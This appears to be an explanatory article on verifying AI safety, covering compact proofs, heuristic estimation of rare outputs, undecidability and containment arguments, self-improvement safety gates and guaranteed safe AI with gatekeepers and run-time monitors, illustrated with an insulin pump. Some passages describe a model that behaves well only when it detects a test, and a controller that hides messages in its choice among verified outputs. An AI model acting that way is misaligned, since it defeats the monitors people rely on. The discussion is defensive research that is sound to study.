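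Proofs can also expose a wrong explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Explanations of such networks in earlier papers had missed much of their structure. Proofs based on the new explanation gave accuracy bounds for a large fraction of the networks, and many of those without a bound turned out not to fit the explanation.

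In all this work, people had to write a proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of features. The proof tracks the difference between the model and this description:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error,

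where K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 295. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gives a useful bound within a single ReLU layer but only a vacuous one for the whole model.

Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. This should tighten future bounds, though not by nearly enough on its own.

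### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way around the noise is to estimate what typically happens instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has made this its main line of work. A heuristic argument, in ARC's sense, derives an estimate from a network's structure using plausible but unproved assumptions. The standard assumption is the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. Anyone who finds one can add it to the argument and revise the estimate.

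A small example is the network y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.5. We want to know how often y exceeds 3.

1. Each difference has mean 0 and variance 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.
2. The ReLU of such a variable has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34.
3. The mean of y is therefore 0.80. If the two terms are independent, its variance is 0.68.
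4. If y also follows a normal distribution, 3 is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and y exceeds it with probability 0.38 per cent.

The terms are not independent, since one of them is always 0. Taking this into account lowers the variance to 0.36 and the estimate to 0.013 per cent. The true value is 0.27 per cent, so the correction made the estimate worse. The remaining error comes from assuming that y is normal. A better argument uses the fact that y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which gives the exact answer. Accounting for more structure eventually gives the right answer, but a single step can make the estimate worse, and the estimate alone does not show how far off it is.

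ARC calls such estimates mechanistic and contrasts them with sampling, which assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network with n-bit inputs whose known structure suggests an average output of 0. If the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs, sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because the known structure gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those hundred. This difference matters for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Sampling would miss the bad behavior, but an estimator that works from the parameters might identify the mechanism responsible.

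### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested both approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how likely a random input was to make the model choose a particular next token. They first measured these probabilities by running each model 4.3 billion times on each type of input, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

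Importance sampling makes the rare output more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose an output occurs only when two particular tokens are in the input, each with probability 1 in 1,000, so the output's probability is one in a million. If the researcher raises each token's probability to 1 in 10, the output occurs in 1 per cent of runs. Each occurrence counts for (0.001/0.1)² = 0.0001, so the estimate is still one in a million. Wu and Hilton tried two versions, both of which use gradients to choose which tokens to make more common.

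Their main heuristic method splits the numbers in the model's last layer into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion artificial samples. The method doesn't need to find an input that causes the rare output.

Both versions of importance sampling beat the heuristic method, which beat the best guess possible from ordinary sampling. But importance sampling works only if a search can find inputs that produce the output in question. Wu and Hilton mention a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces one particular output is computationally infeasible, yet treating the output as random immediately gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

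The experiment was also much simpler than the problem that motivates it. The tokens in each input were independent of one another, and the behaviour was a single token, which a developer could easily filter out, while a harmful plan might take thousands. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues the work on single tokens with a method that splits a rare event into stages. If an input must pass six score levels, and one in ten of the inputs that reach each level passes it, the event's probability is one in a million, but no stage is hard to sample.

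### Beating random sampling

ARC's strongest results so far concern networks with random parameters. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain ReLU networks without attention. They estimate a given network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network on any of them. As in the example above, they carry means and variances through the layers. They also track correlations between neurons and higher-order cumulants, which describe how far a distribution departs from a normal one.

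They prove that for wide enough networks of fixed depth, their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy, by a factor proportional to the number of neurons per layer. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

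The advantage is greatest for rare events. With compute equal to 5,695 runs of a four-layer network, sampling is useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. ARC's algorithm estimated probabilities 100 times smaller, around 1 in 570,000, with a typical error of less than 30 per cent. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says only that the algorithm sometimes achieves this. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms.

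None of this applies to trained language models yet. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, so the small terms that the algorithm drops may be the important ones. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the network stopped being random as it learned.

ARC conjectures that an estimator can match sampling on any network if it is given a suitable explanation, which need be no longer than the network up to a constant factor. On highly structured networks, the estimator should do much better than sampling. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it has three properties, each with probability one in a million. If the explanation shows that the properties are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to confirm by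 sampling. But if the properties always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

A compact proof is sound, so it gives a guarantee, whereas a heuristic argument gives only an estimate, which can be wrong in either direction. For trained networks, the estimate also lacks the confidence level that a safety test on held-out data provides. A heuristic estimate is of little use for an insulin pump, whose network could be small enough to verify. It is more attractive for very large networks, where a sound method may prove nothing. ARC hopes to train models to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, but training could lower the estimate without lowering the actual probability, so the estimator would have to stay accurate under optimisation.

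### The objection that explanations are incomplete

Both approaches need an explanation of the network, and nobody has a complete one for a large model. Researchers usually explain a language model through a stand-in, a sparser network that imitates one layer and has features with readable labels. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested such stand-ins for five open model families. They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence, and measured the overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In the worst layer, the overlap was between 0.27 and 0.70 after one word was replaced with a synonym, and between 0.05 and 0.38 after a full rephrasing. An overlap of 0.05 means that only about two of the 20 features stayed. In one case, a reworded request about culturing a pathogen activated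 features for workplace culture, so a safety auditor relying on the features would have let it through.

Some of the instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21 per cent of the single-synonym changes. Better training of the stand-ins also helps. Ladner and Althoff included a verifier's bound in the training metric, which cut the proven maximum difference between one layer of GPT-2 and its stand-in by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive a rewording. Ladner and Althoff also checked each layer separately, because current verifiers cannot follow a whole set of inputs through the full model.

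In a compact proof, an incomplete explanation weakens the bound but cannot make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade explanations, since a good explanation should allow a short proof of a tight bound. This addresses the worry that an explanation might mislead, but it does not help a developer whose bound is too weak to guarantee anything.

ARC replies that people do not need to understand the explanation. It could be as large and unreadable as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it. ARC also hopes to build it during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. Watching the training may be essential, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's parameters were scrambled in this way,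 no analysis of the finished network could explain it.

For now this is a research plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at ARC, says that the group does not fully understand how to identify learned structure and pass it to an estimator in any non-trivial case. It adds that continued failure to find such a case would be "a huge red flag".

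## What undecidability results rule out

Several papers argue that no method will ever be able to verify advanced AI. Most build on theorems about undecidable problems, which are yes-or-no questions that no single program can answer correctly in every case.

### Rice's theorem

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite.

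In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result, that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. "Delivers more than 10 units of insulin for at least one glucose reading" is both. "Has fewer than 100 lines of code" is not semantic, and it is easy to check.

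The standard proof, given in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), shows that a checker for the property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever delivers more than 10 units. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, we write a pump controller that does the following for every glucose reading.

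1. It runs M on w and ignores the result.
2. If M stops, it delivers 11 units.

If M halts on w, this controller gives an overdose. If M runs forever, the controller never reaches the second step and delivers nothing. The checker could therefore be used to decide whether M halts on w, and no program can do that for every M and w. The same construction works for other semantic properties if a suitable program replaces "delivers 11 units".

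The theorem rules out a checker that always stops, is always right and works on every program. It allows a checker that lacks any one of these features. For example, a checker could approve a controller if its final step replaces any dose above 10 with 10, and answer "unknown" otherwise. This checker is sound, but it would fail to approve many harmless controllers.

Restricting the programs can also make the question decidable. If a controller has to produce a dose within one second, and the sensor can report only 400 different values, a computer can run all 400 cases. A controller that uses the last 12 readings has about 10³¹ cases, which is far too many to run, but the question is still decidable because the number is finite. Verifying the ReLU networks discussed earlier is also decidable, though it can take impractically long.

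Some individual programs are hard to prove safe or unsafe. Suppose a pump's controller searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and delivers 11 units if it finds one. Mathematicians have looked for such a number since the eighteenth century without finding one or proving that none exists, so nobody can currently prove this controller safe or unsafe. A regulator can still refuse to approve the pump without settling the question, and the designer can write a different controller.

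### The containment argument

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this mathematics to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the best human minds. Their argument has four steps.

1. To contain a superintelligence, a control program must let it act if and only if the action will not harm humans. The control program must therefore decide whether running a program R on an input D, the state of the world, will cause harm.
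2. Consider a program that runs some other program T on an input I and then does something harmful. If running T is harmless in itself, this program causes harm exactly when T halts on I. Deciding harm for every R and D would therefore solve the halting problem.
3. A superintelligence must be able to run any program, its input may contain any program, and at least one harmful action is available to it.
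4. Containing a superintelligence is therefore impossible.

The second step is a correct proof, but the third does not establish the conclusion. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers routinely predict what specific programs will do, and researchers have formally verified an operating system. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. People, for example, can in principle carry out any computation with pencil and paper, but they have reasons for the ones they choose.

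Even a system that runs arbitrary programs can have provable properties. Suppose a pump lets its user upload any program to calculate the dose, stops the program after one second, and delivers the result or 10 units, whichever is smaller. Nobody can predict what every uploaded program will calculate, but the pump provably never delivers more than 10 units at a time.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. They mention about 40 programs with five internal states that researchers believed, but could not prove, would never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state programs with a computer-checked proof. People therefore solved these cases without a general method, although it took decades and the programs are far simpler than any modern AI system.

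The definition of containment is also very demanding, because the control program must allow every harmless action. Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, as saying that the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable". That is fair for an algorithm that may run forever, but a control program could instead block any action it has not proved harmless within an hour. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions exist, and say that the best case is a small but positive error rate. With a sound verifier, however, the errors can be limited to blocking harmless actions.

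CSER does not claim that AI systems will be easy to predict in practice. Complex programs can have unintended consequences, which it calls a great potential source of risk.

### Designing systems so that a proof exists

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can check whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, so they propose building systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. The guarantee would then come from the architecture. They also want every system to reach a final state after finitely many steps.

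For the pump, the building blocks might be fixed doses between 0 and 10 units, the average of two doses, the smaller of two doses, and a choice between two doses that depends on the glucose reading. Each operation turns doses between 0 and 10 into another dose between 0 and 10, so any controller built this way, however large, outputs a dose in that range. A gradient search could set all the glucose thresholds, and all the fixed doses within the range, without affecting the proof. However, the designer cannot add two doses together unless something else limits the total.

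Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restrictions could work for a superintelligence. They argue that problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change require general programming languages and unrestricted information about the world. Computability theory doesn't settle whether they are right. The pump with uploaded programs shows that a system can run any calculation and still have a proof about its output. The lack of a precise specification of harm, discussed earlier, seems a more serious obstacle than Rice's theorem.

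### Safety as never making a false claim

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that, under their definitions, no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. The system receives a problem and returns either an answer or "don't know". It is safe if it never gives a false answer, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

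In the simplest version of the proof, the system A is deterministic and always responds. A program G runs A on the question "Does G halt?" If A answers yes, G runs forever; otherwise, G halts. A yes would therefore be false, so a safe system never gives it, and G halts. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this by the same reasoning. But A cannot give that answer, so it is not an AGI. Retraining A to handle G does not help, because the same construction produces a new G for the retrained system.

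Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to problems with a time limit. For any T, there is a program that A cannot correctly classify as still running after T steps unless A itself runs for nearly T steps, although a person who trusts A has a short proof that it is still running. They also relax the definition of safety to allow probabilities that are off by up to 0.25, and show that A must still abstain on a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

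The human has an advantage only because the human is allowed to assume that A is safe, and the same argument can be applied to people. Suppose Alice never says anything false. The sentence "Alice will never assert this sentence" is then true, and Bob, who trusts her, can say that it is true, but Alice cannot. By the paper's standard Alice lacks general intelligence, though it is hard to see what ability she is missing. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior.

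Safety in this sense means not giving false answers, so the theorem does not limit a pump controller that only chooses doses. It does apply to an AI system used as a verifier, which must sometimes answer "unknown" if it is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and note that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The paper is a preprint with no journal or conference listed, but its main proof is short and closely follows Gödel's and Turing's. Readers could still dispute whether its definitions capture what people mean by safety and general intelligence.

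### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

In the April 2026 preprint *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan argues that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour, because some behaviours contain too much information. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, but a million random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Hasan applies this measure to records of an AI system's input, its output and the policy that the output must obey. He assumes that a large share of all possible records comply with the policy, so some compliant records must be very complex.

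For large enough n, a sound formal system cannot prove the combined statement "this record complies with the policy and its complexity exceeds n". This theorem adapts a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose the system could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000 bits. A program could then search all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, and print the record it describes. The program might be 10,000 bits long, plus about 20 bits to write down n. A program of about 10,000 bits would then print a record that supposedly needs more than a million, which is a contradiction.

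Hasan's conclusion that some compliant records can never receive a certificate does not follow, because a certificate has to prove only compliance, not high complexity. Suppose a record contains a million random sensor readings and a dose of 4 units, and the policy sets a maximum of 10. The record is very complex, but the proof of compliance is that 4 is less than 10. Whenever a computer can check compliance by a calculation that always finishes, the steps of that calculation are a proof. For a policy such as "the program in this output never gives an overdose", any fixed proof system lacks proofs for some true cases, but this already follows from the older theorems.

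Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. That may be a good design, but if the paper's conclusion were right, some compliant outputs would have no proof to attach.

### Safety gates for self-improving systems

If an AI system repeatedly changes its own parameters, even rare errors in checking those changes add up. A check that accepts one in 1,000 unsafe changes has a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one of 1,000 unsafe proposals. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) argues that a classifier cannot solve this problem in the long run but a verifier can.

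At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability tₙ. Scrivens requires the sum of all the δₙ to be finite, so that the system has a chance of never accepting an unsafe change. The sum of all the tₙ must be infinite, so that improvement never stops. The theorem assumes that the classifier sees certain features of each change, and that safe and unsafe changes overlap on these features, so that no set of feature values contains only safe changes. Under a further condition on how much the two kinds differ,

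tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C and β are constants and β is less than 1. Lowering the risk therefore forces the classifier to reject more safe changes. If δₙ falls like 1/n², for example, the sum of the tₙ is finite. Scrivens acknowledges that a classifier might meet both requirements if the risk falls more slowly, as 1/(n ln² n) does.

The theory also limits what a classifier can achieve in a finite run. Suppose the classifier uses a single score that is normally distributed for both safe and unsafe changes, with means one standard deviation apart. The designer allows the δₙ to total 1 and divides this equally among the steps. The table compares the best possible classifier with a verifier that accepts half of all safe changes, assuming every proposed change is safe.

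| Steps | Permitted δ at each step | Safe changes the classifier accepts | Classifier's total | Verifier's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 9 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.33% | 33 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0087% | 87 | 500,000 |

Scrivens's verifier starts from a system already proved safe with a margin m, and a bound L on how much the behaviour can change per unit change in the parameters. It accepts any new parameters within a distance m/L of the original ones. Suppose a pump provably keeps glucose at or above 76 mg/dL in a model of the body, and the safe minimum is 70, so m is 6. If L is 300 mg/dL per unit, any parameter change smaller than 0.02 is safe.

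This rule is itself a simple classifier of changes. The theorem does not apply to it because the rule uses the parameters themselves, and no change within a distance of m/L is unsafe, so the overlap assumption fails. The theorem is therefore about the information a gate has about each change, and it does not show that classification is inherently worse than verification.

In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested 18 classifiers on a small network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. None met both requirements. One fixed neural network, for example, accepted 37 per cent of unsafe changes and 42 per cent of safe ones. In a separate test, the distance rule accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe. However, these changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones used to test the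 classifiers, and a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. The distance rule accepted no changes of the larger size.

The rule is sound only if L is correct. Scrivens calculated provable values of L for networks with up to 17,408 parameters but estimated it from samples in other experiments. In one of five runs with a simulated robot arm, the rule accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. Scrivens also applied the rule while fine-tuning a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, again with an estimated L. The rule accepted 158 of 200 updates, and the model passed a ten-prompt safety test at each of the other 42. With a stricter test of 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and was still classed as unsafe at the end of the run.

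Both papers are preprints, and the experiments are Scrivens's own. For a large language model, the distance rule would need a proven value of L and a starting model already proved safe. Passing ten or even fifty prompts does not prove that a model is safe.

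## Guaranteed safe AI: a world model, a specification and a verifier

The undecidability theorems do not prevent designers from building systems with a proof in mind. In May 2024, Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a general framework for doing this. They call it guaranteed safe AI, and it covers a family of approaches. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) traces one of these approaches to a September 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro.

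### What the definition requires

A guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that establishes how far the system meets the specification in that model. The verifier's result may be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or a comparable assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should reflect the level of risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. They also say the world model should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where feasible.

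The definition doesn't restrict how people build the AI, so a network that came out of a gradient search can qualify.

The formal version has four parts.

- A policy π gives the probability of each action after each history of observations and actions.
- A world model m takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
- A specification ψ assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of policy and world model.
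- A verifier V calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), and returns a set of values in which it must lie.

The system is guaranteed safe if the verifier's result falls within a permissible set. For an insulin pump, ψ might be the lowest probability, over everything the world model allows, that glucose stays at 70 mg/dL or above, and the permissible set might run from 0.999 to 1. The pump passes if the verifier shows that ψ is between 0.9995 and 1. It fails if the verifier can only show that ψ is between 0.95 and 1, even if the true value is 0.9999.

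In the July 2024 version, Dalrymple and colleagues deal with uncertainty more explicitly, asking for a world model that can represent both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. They also add a definition of harm and a footnote conceding that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

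### Why claims about outcomes need a world model

An insulin pump's software processes the sensor reading and the dose, but it does not contain the patient's true glucose level. Half a unit of insulin may be harmless to one patient and dangerous to another who injected insulin by hand ten minutes earlier, even if the program and sensor reading are the same for both. Analysis of the program alone cannot distinguish these patients, so a proof about glucose also needs premises about what insulin does in the body, which the world model supplies.

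The world model does not have to describe everything. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification is that the Rust program does the same as the C program and lacks certain security flaws. The world model only has to state which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.

The model for a pump has to include the patient's behaviour, which is hard to predict. An accurate model of a person would itself be a very advanced AI, and probably one that nobody could inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a nondeterministic model instead, which lists the things a person might do without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every listed behaviour.

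### A pump with all three components

Suppose a patient's glucose sensor reads 200 mg/dL, and the patient announces a meal of 60 grams of carbohydrate. The specification requires glucose to stay at or above 70 mg/dL for the next four hours with probability at least 0.999. The world model contains four statements, with numbers invented for this example.

- The sensor is within 15 mg/dL of true glucose, except with probability 0.001 at most.
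- Each unit of insulin lowers glucose by between 30 and 50 mg/dL.
- The patient eats anything from none of the meal to all of it, and each gram raises glucose by between 2.5 and 3.5 mg/dL.
- The patient may go for a walk, which lowers glucose by up to 20 mg/dL.

To keep the arithmetic short, the model adds these effects together and ignores their timing, which a real model could not do. The verifier looks for the worst case. True glucose is 185, the patient eats nothing and goes for a walk, and each unit lowers glucose by 50. A dose of d units is safe if

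185 − 20 − 50d ≥ 70,

so the largest dose with a guarantee is 1.9 units.

A designer who used average values would choose a much larger dose, 6.5 units. That dose brings glucose to 120 mg/dL if the sensor is exact, the patient eats the whole meal and stays at home, each gram adds 3 mg/dL and each unit removes 40. But it would put a patient who skipped the meal in serious danger. If patients skip 2 per cent of announced meals, a model that uses that single probability would rate the dose about 98 per cent safe. The model that lists possible behaviours allows for a skipped meal, so under that model the dose has no safety guarantee.

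The cautious dose can leave glucose too high. On the same average values, a patient who takes 1.9 units and eats the whole meal ends up at 304 mg/dL unless the pump gives more insulin later. A designer can reduce this excess by shortening the list of possibilities. Suppose the pump waits until the patient confirms having eaten at least 40 grams. Glucose then rises by at least 100, the largest dose with a guarantee increases to 3.9 units, and the average patient ends up at 224. The improvement comes entirely from better information about the patient, and the controller can stay the same.

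### The three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The levels run from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications, and 0 to 10 for verifiers. The table shows some of them, with examples for the pump.

| Component | Level | What the designer has | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 | No model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | A controller trained directly on patient records |
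| World model | 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts glucose |
| World model | 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The four statements above, after an endocrinologist has checked them |
| World model | 4 | A model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics | None exists for the human body |
| World model | 5 | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world | "Never more than 10 units at a time" |
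| Specification | 2 | A rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | "Do not endanger the patient" |
| Specification | 3 | A hand-written formal rule for a limited property | "Glucose stays at 70 or above" |
| Specification | 4 | A logical formula in which networks recognise some of the concepts | "No large doses while the patient is asleep", where a network detects sleep |
| Specification | 7 | A complete formal account of what people want in every context | None exists |
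| Verifier | 1 | Ad hoc tests | A week of trials |
| Verifier | 6 | Sampling that would cover every case if it ran forever | Random simulated days |
| Verifier | 8 | Sampling with a formula for how much remains unchecked | Simulated days with a bound on the untested cases |
| Verifier | 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure | A long computer proof of the limit of 1.9 units |
| Verifier | 10 | The same, with a proof that people can read and check | The one-line calculation above |

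World-model level 2 lies between the simulator and the audited models. A machine learning system generates many candidate causal models, and people test whether the system gives enough weight to the ones scientists already trust. Learned Bayesian world models belong to this level.

For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues require a formula for what remains unchecked, which puts the cut-off for verifiers at level 8. They give no cut-off in words for the other two scales, but they sort existing research proposals into those that count as guaranteed safe AI, those that might, and those that do not.

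One system can combine several levels. For example, a designer may be able to describe a pump's motor very rigorously but its wearer only loosely. The overall guarantee is no better than its weakest premise, so a high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. If a simulator is badly trained, a level 10 proof based on it shows only that the pump is safe in the simulation.

A specification also differs from a reward because Dalrymple and colleagues require it to have an upper limit. Once a system fully satisfies the specification, it gains nothing by going further. A pump that keeps glucose above 70 has met its specification, but if it had an unlimited reward for higher glucose, it could always score higher by raising glucose more. The limit reduces over-optimisation but does not remove it, because a capable planner could still find a harmful action that meets a flawed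 specification.

### How errors in the model add up

The statements in the world model may be false. For a model with a list of possibilities, an error means that something happens outside the list. Suppose the probability of this is at most ε at each step, whatever has happened so far. If a proof shows that a policy meets the specification for n steps in the model, then Dalrymple and colleagues note that it does so in the real world with probability at least

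(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 37 per cent. A pump that acts every five minutes takes 1,000 steps in about three and a half days. Over one day, or 288 steps, the bound is still only 75 per cent. To get a bound of 99 per cent over 30 days, the designer would need an error probability of about one in 860,000 per step.

These figures are lower limits, and the true probability of safety may be much higher, because most errors in the model will not hurt anyone. If a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 52 mg/dL when the model allows at most 50, a patient at 180 is in no danger. But the proof does not cover what happens after an error, so the calculation has to count every error as a failure.

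Verifying a shorter period gives a better bound for that period, such as 94 per cent over five hours, or 60 steps. However, a series of five-hour proofs does not change the bound for the full three and a half days, because the patient still goes through 1,000 steps. To improve that bound, the designer has to make errors rarer or catch them before they do damage.

The model will be wrong less often if it allows for more possibilities. If the designer assumes that the sensor may be off by 25 mg/dL instead of 15, fewer readings will fall outside the range, but the largest dose the guarantee covers in the first example drops from 1.9 to 1.7 units.

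### Gatekeepers, monitors and backups

A designer can apply the verifier to the whole controller before anyone uses it, or to each output as it comes. A gatekeeper sits between the AI and the world and checks each output.

1. The controller, which may be a network of any size, proposes a dose and a proof that the dose meets the specification in the world model.
2. The gatekeeper checks the proof. For 1.9 units it only has to confirm that 200 − 15 − 20 − 50 × 1.9 is at least 70.
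3. If the proof is correct, the pump delivers the dose. Otherwise, the pump uses a backup.

Finding a good plan may take a very capable system, but checking a proof can be simple and take little compute. The gatekeeper also makes the controller's inner workings less important, because even if the controller's goal were to harm the patient, it would still have to propose a dose with a valid proof. Older plans for "boxing" a dangerous AI restricted the channels through which it could act, for example by letting it only answer questions. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal requires every output to pass verification.

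A choice among safe outputs can still carry a hidden message. If eight doses all pass the check, the controller's choice can convey three bits, and over many days its choices could spell out a message. This hardly matters for a pump, but it might matter for a superhuman system whose outputs people read. One solution is to require a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Many useful problems have more than one answer, though, so the designer would have to add conditions until only one remains.

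A run-time monitor checks the world model while the system is in use. If a patient's glucose falls faster than the model allows, the model is wrong, and the pump should stop relying on proofs that assume it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off is not always safe, for example in a self-driving car on a motorway. A pump that stops completely leaves the patient without insulin, which becomes dangerous within hours. The system therefore needs a trustworthy backup, such as a steady dose that a physician has set. The backup can have a more modest specification and rely on weaker assumptions.

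If the monitor catches 99 of every 100 model errors in time for the backup to prevent harm, the effective error probability falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 per step, and the bound for 1,000 steps rises from 37 to 99 per cent. That catch rate needs its own evidence, and it might be hard to achieve for a pump, since nobody can remove insulin from the body once the pump has delivered it. The backup has to take over while recovery is still possible, and certificates for controllers offer ways to prove that it can.

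The gatekeeper and the monitor also need reliable hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the chips. They favour building hardware from simple parts, such as sensors and memory, each with a proof that it meets its specification and a way of revealing tampering. A patient also needs to know that the pump they receive is the one the proof covers. Cryptographic signatures can link a proof to software, but linking it to a physical device requires inspection or tamper-evident hardware.

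### Can a world model be accurate enough?

The most common objection is that a proof applies only to a symbolic model, and nobody has a model that describes the relevant parts of the world precisely. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterial cell with a minimal set of genes. A human body has tens of trillions of much more complicated cells, and even with perfect equations, somebody would have to measure the body's starting state. On this view, engineers can estimate how often a pump or a drone will fail but cannot guarantee that it won't, and the threats people most fear from AI, such as engineered viruses and mass manipulation, are even harder to model.

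Supporters reply that a world model has to be sound but need not be precise. A model is a sound overapproximation if it allows every future that can happen, even if it also allows many that cannot. The pump's model does not describe any cells, but if its four statements are true, the limit of 1.9 units is correct. More precise knowledge would allow larger doses but would not make the 1.9-unit limit safer.

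The same idea works between two levels of detail. Suppose a model divides glucose into bands of 10 mg/dL. If true glucose can move from 104 to 97 in one step, the model must allow a move from the band 100–109 to the band 90–99. When this holds for every possible step, a proof that the model never enters a band below 70 also proves that true glucose never falls below 70. For world models at level 4, Dalrymple and colleagues want a proof of this relation down to the laws of physics.

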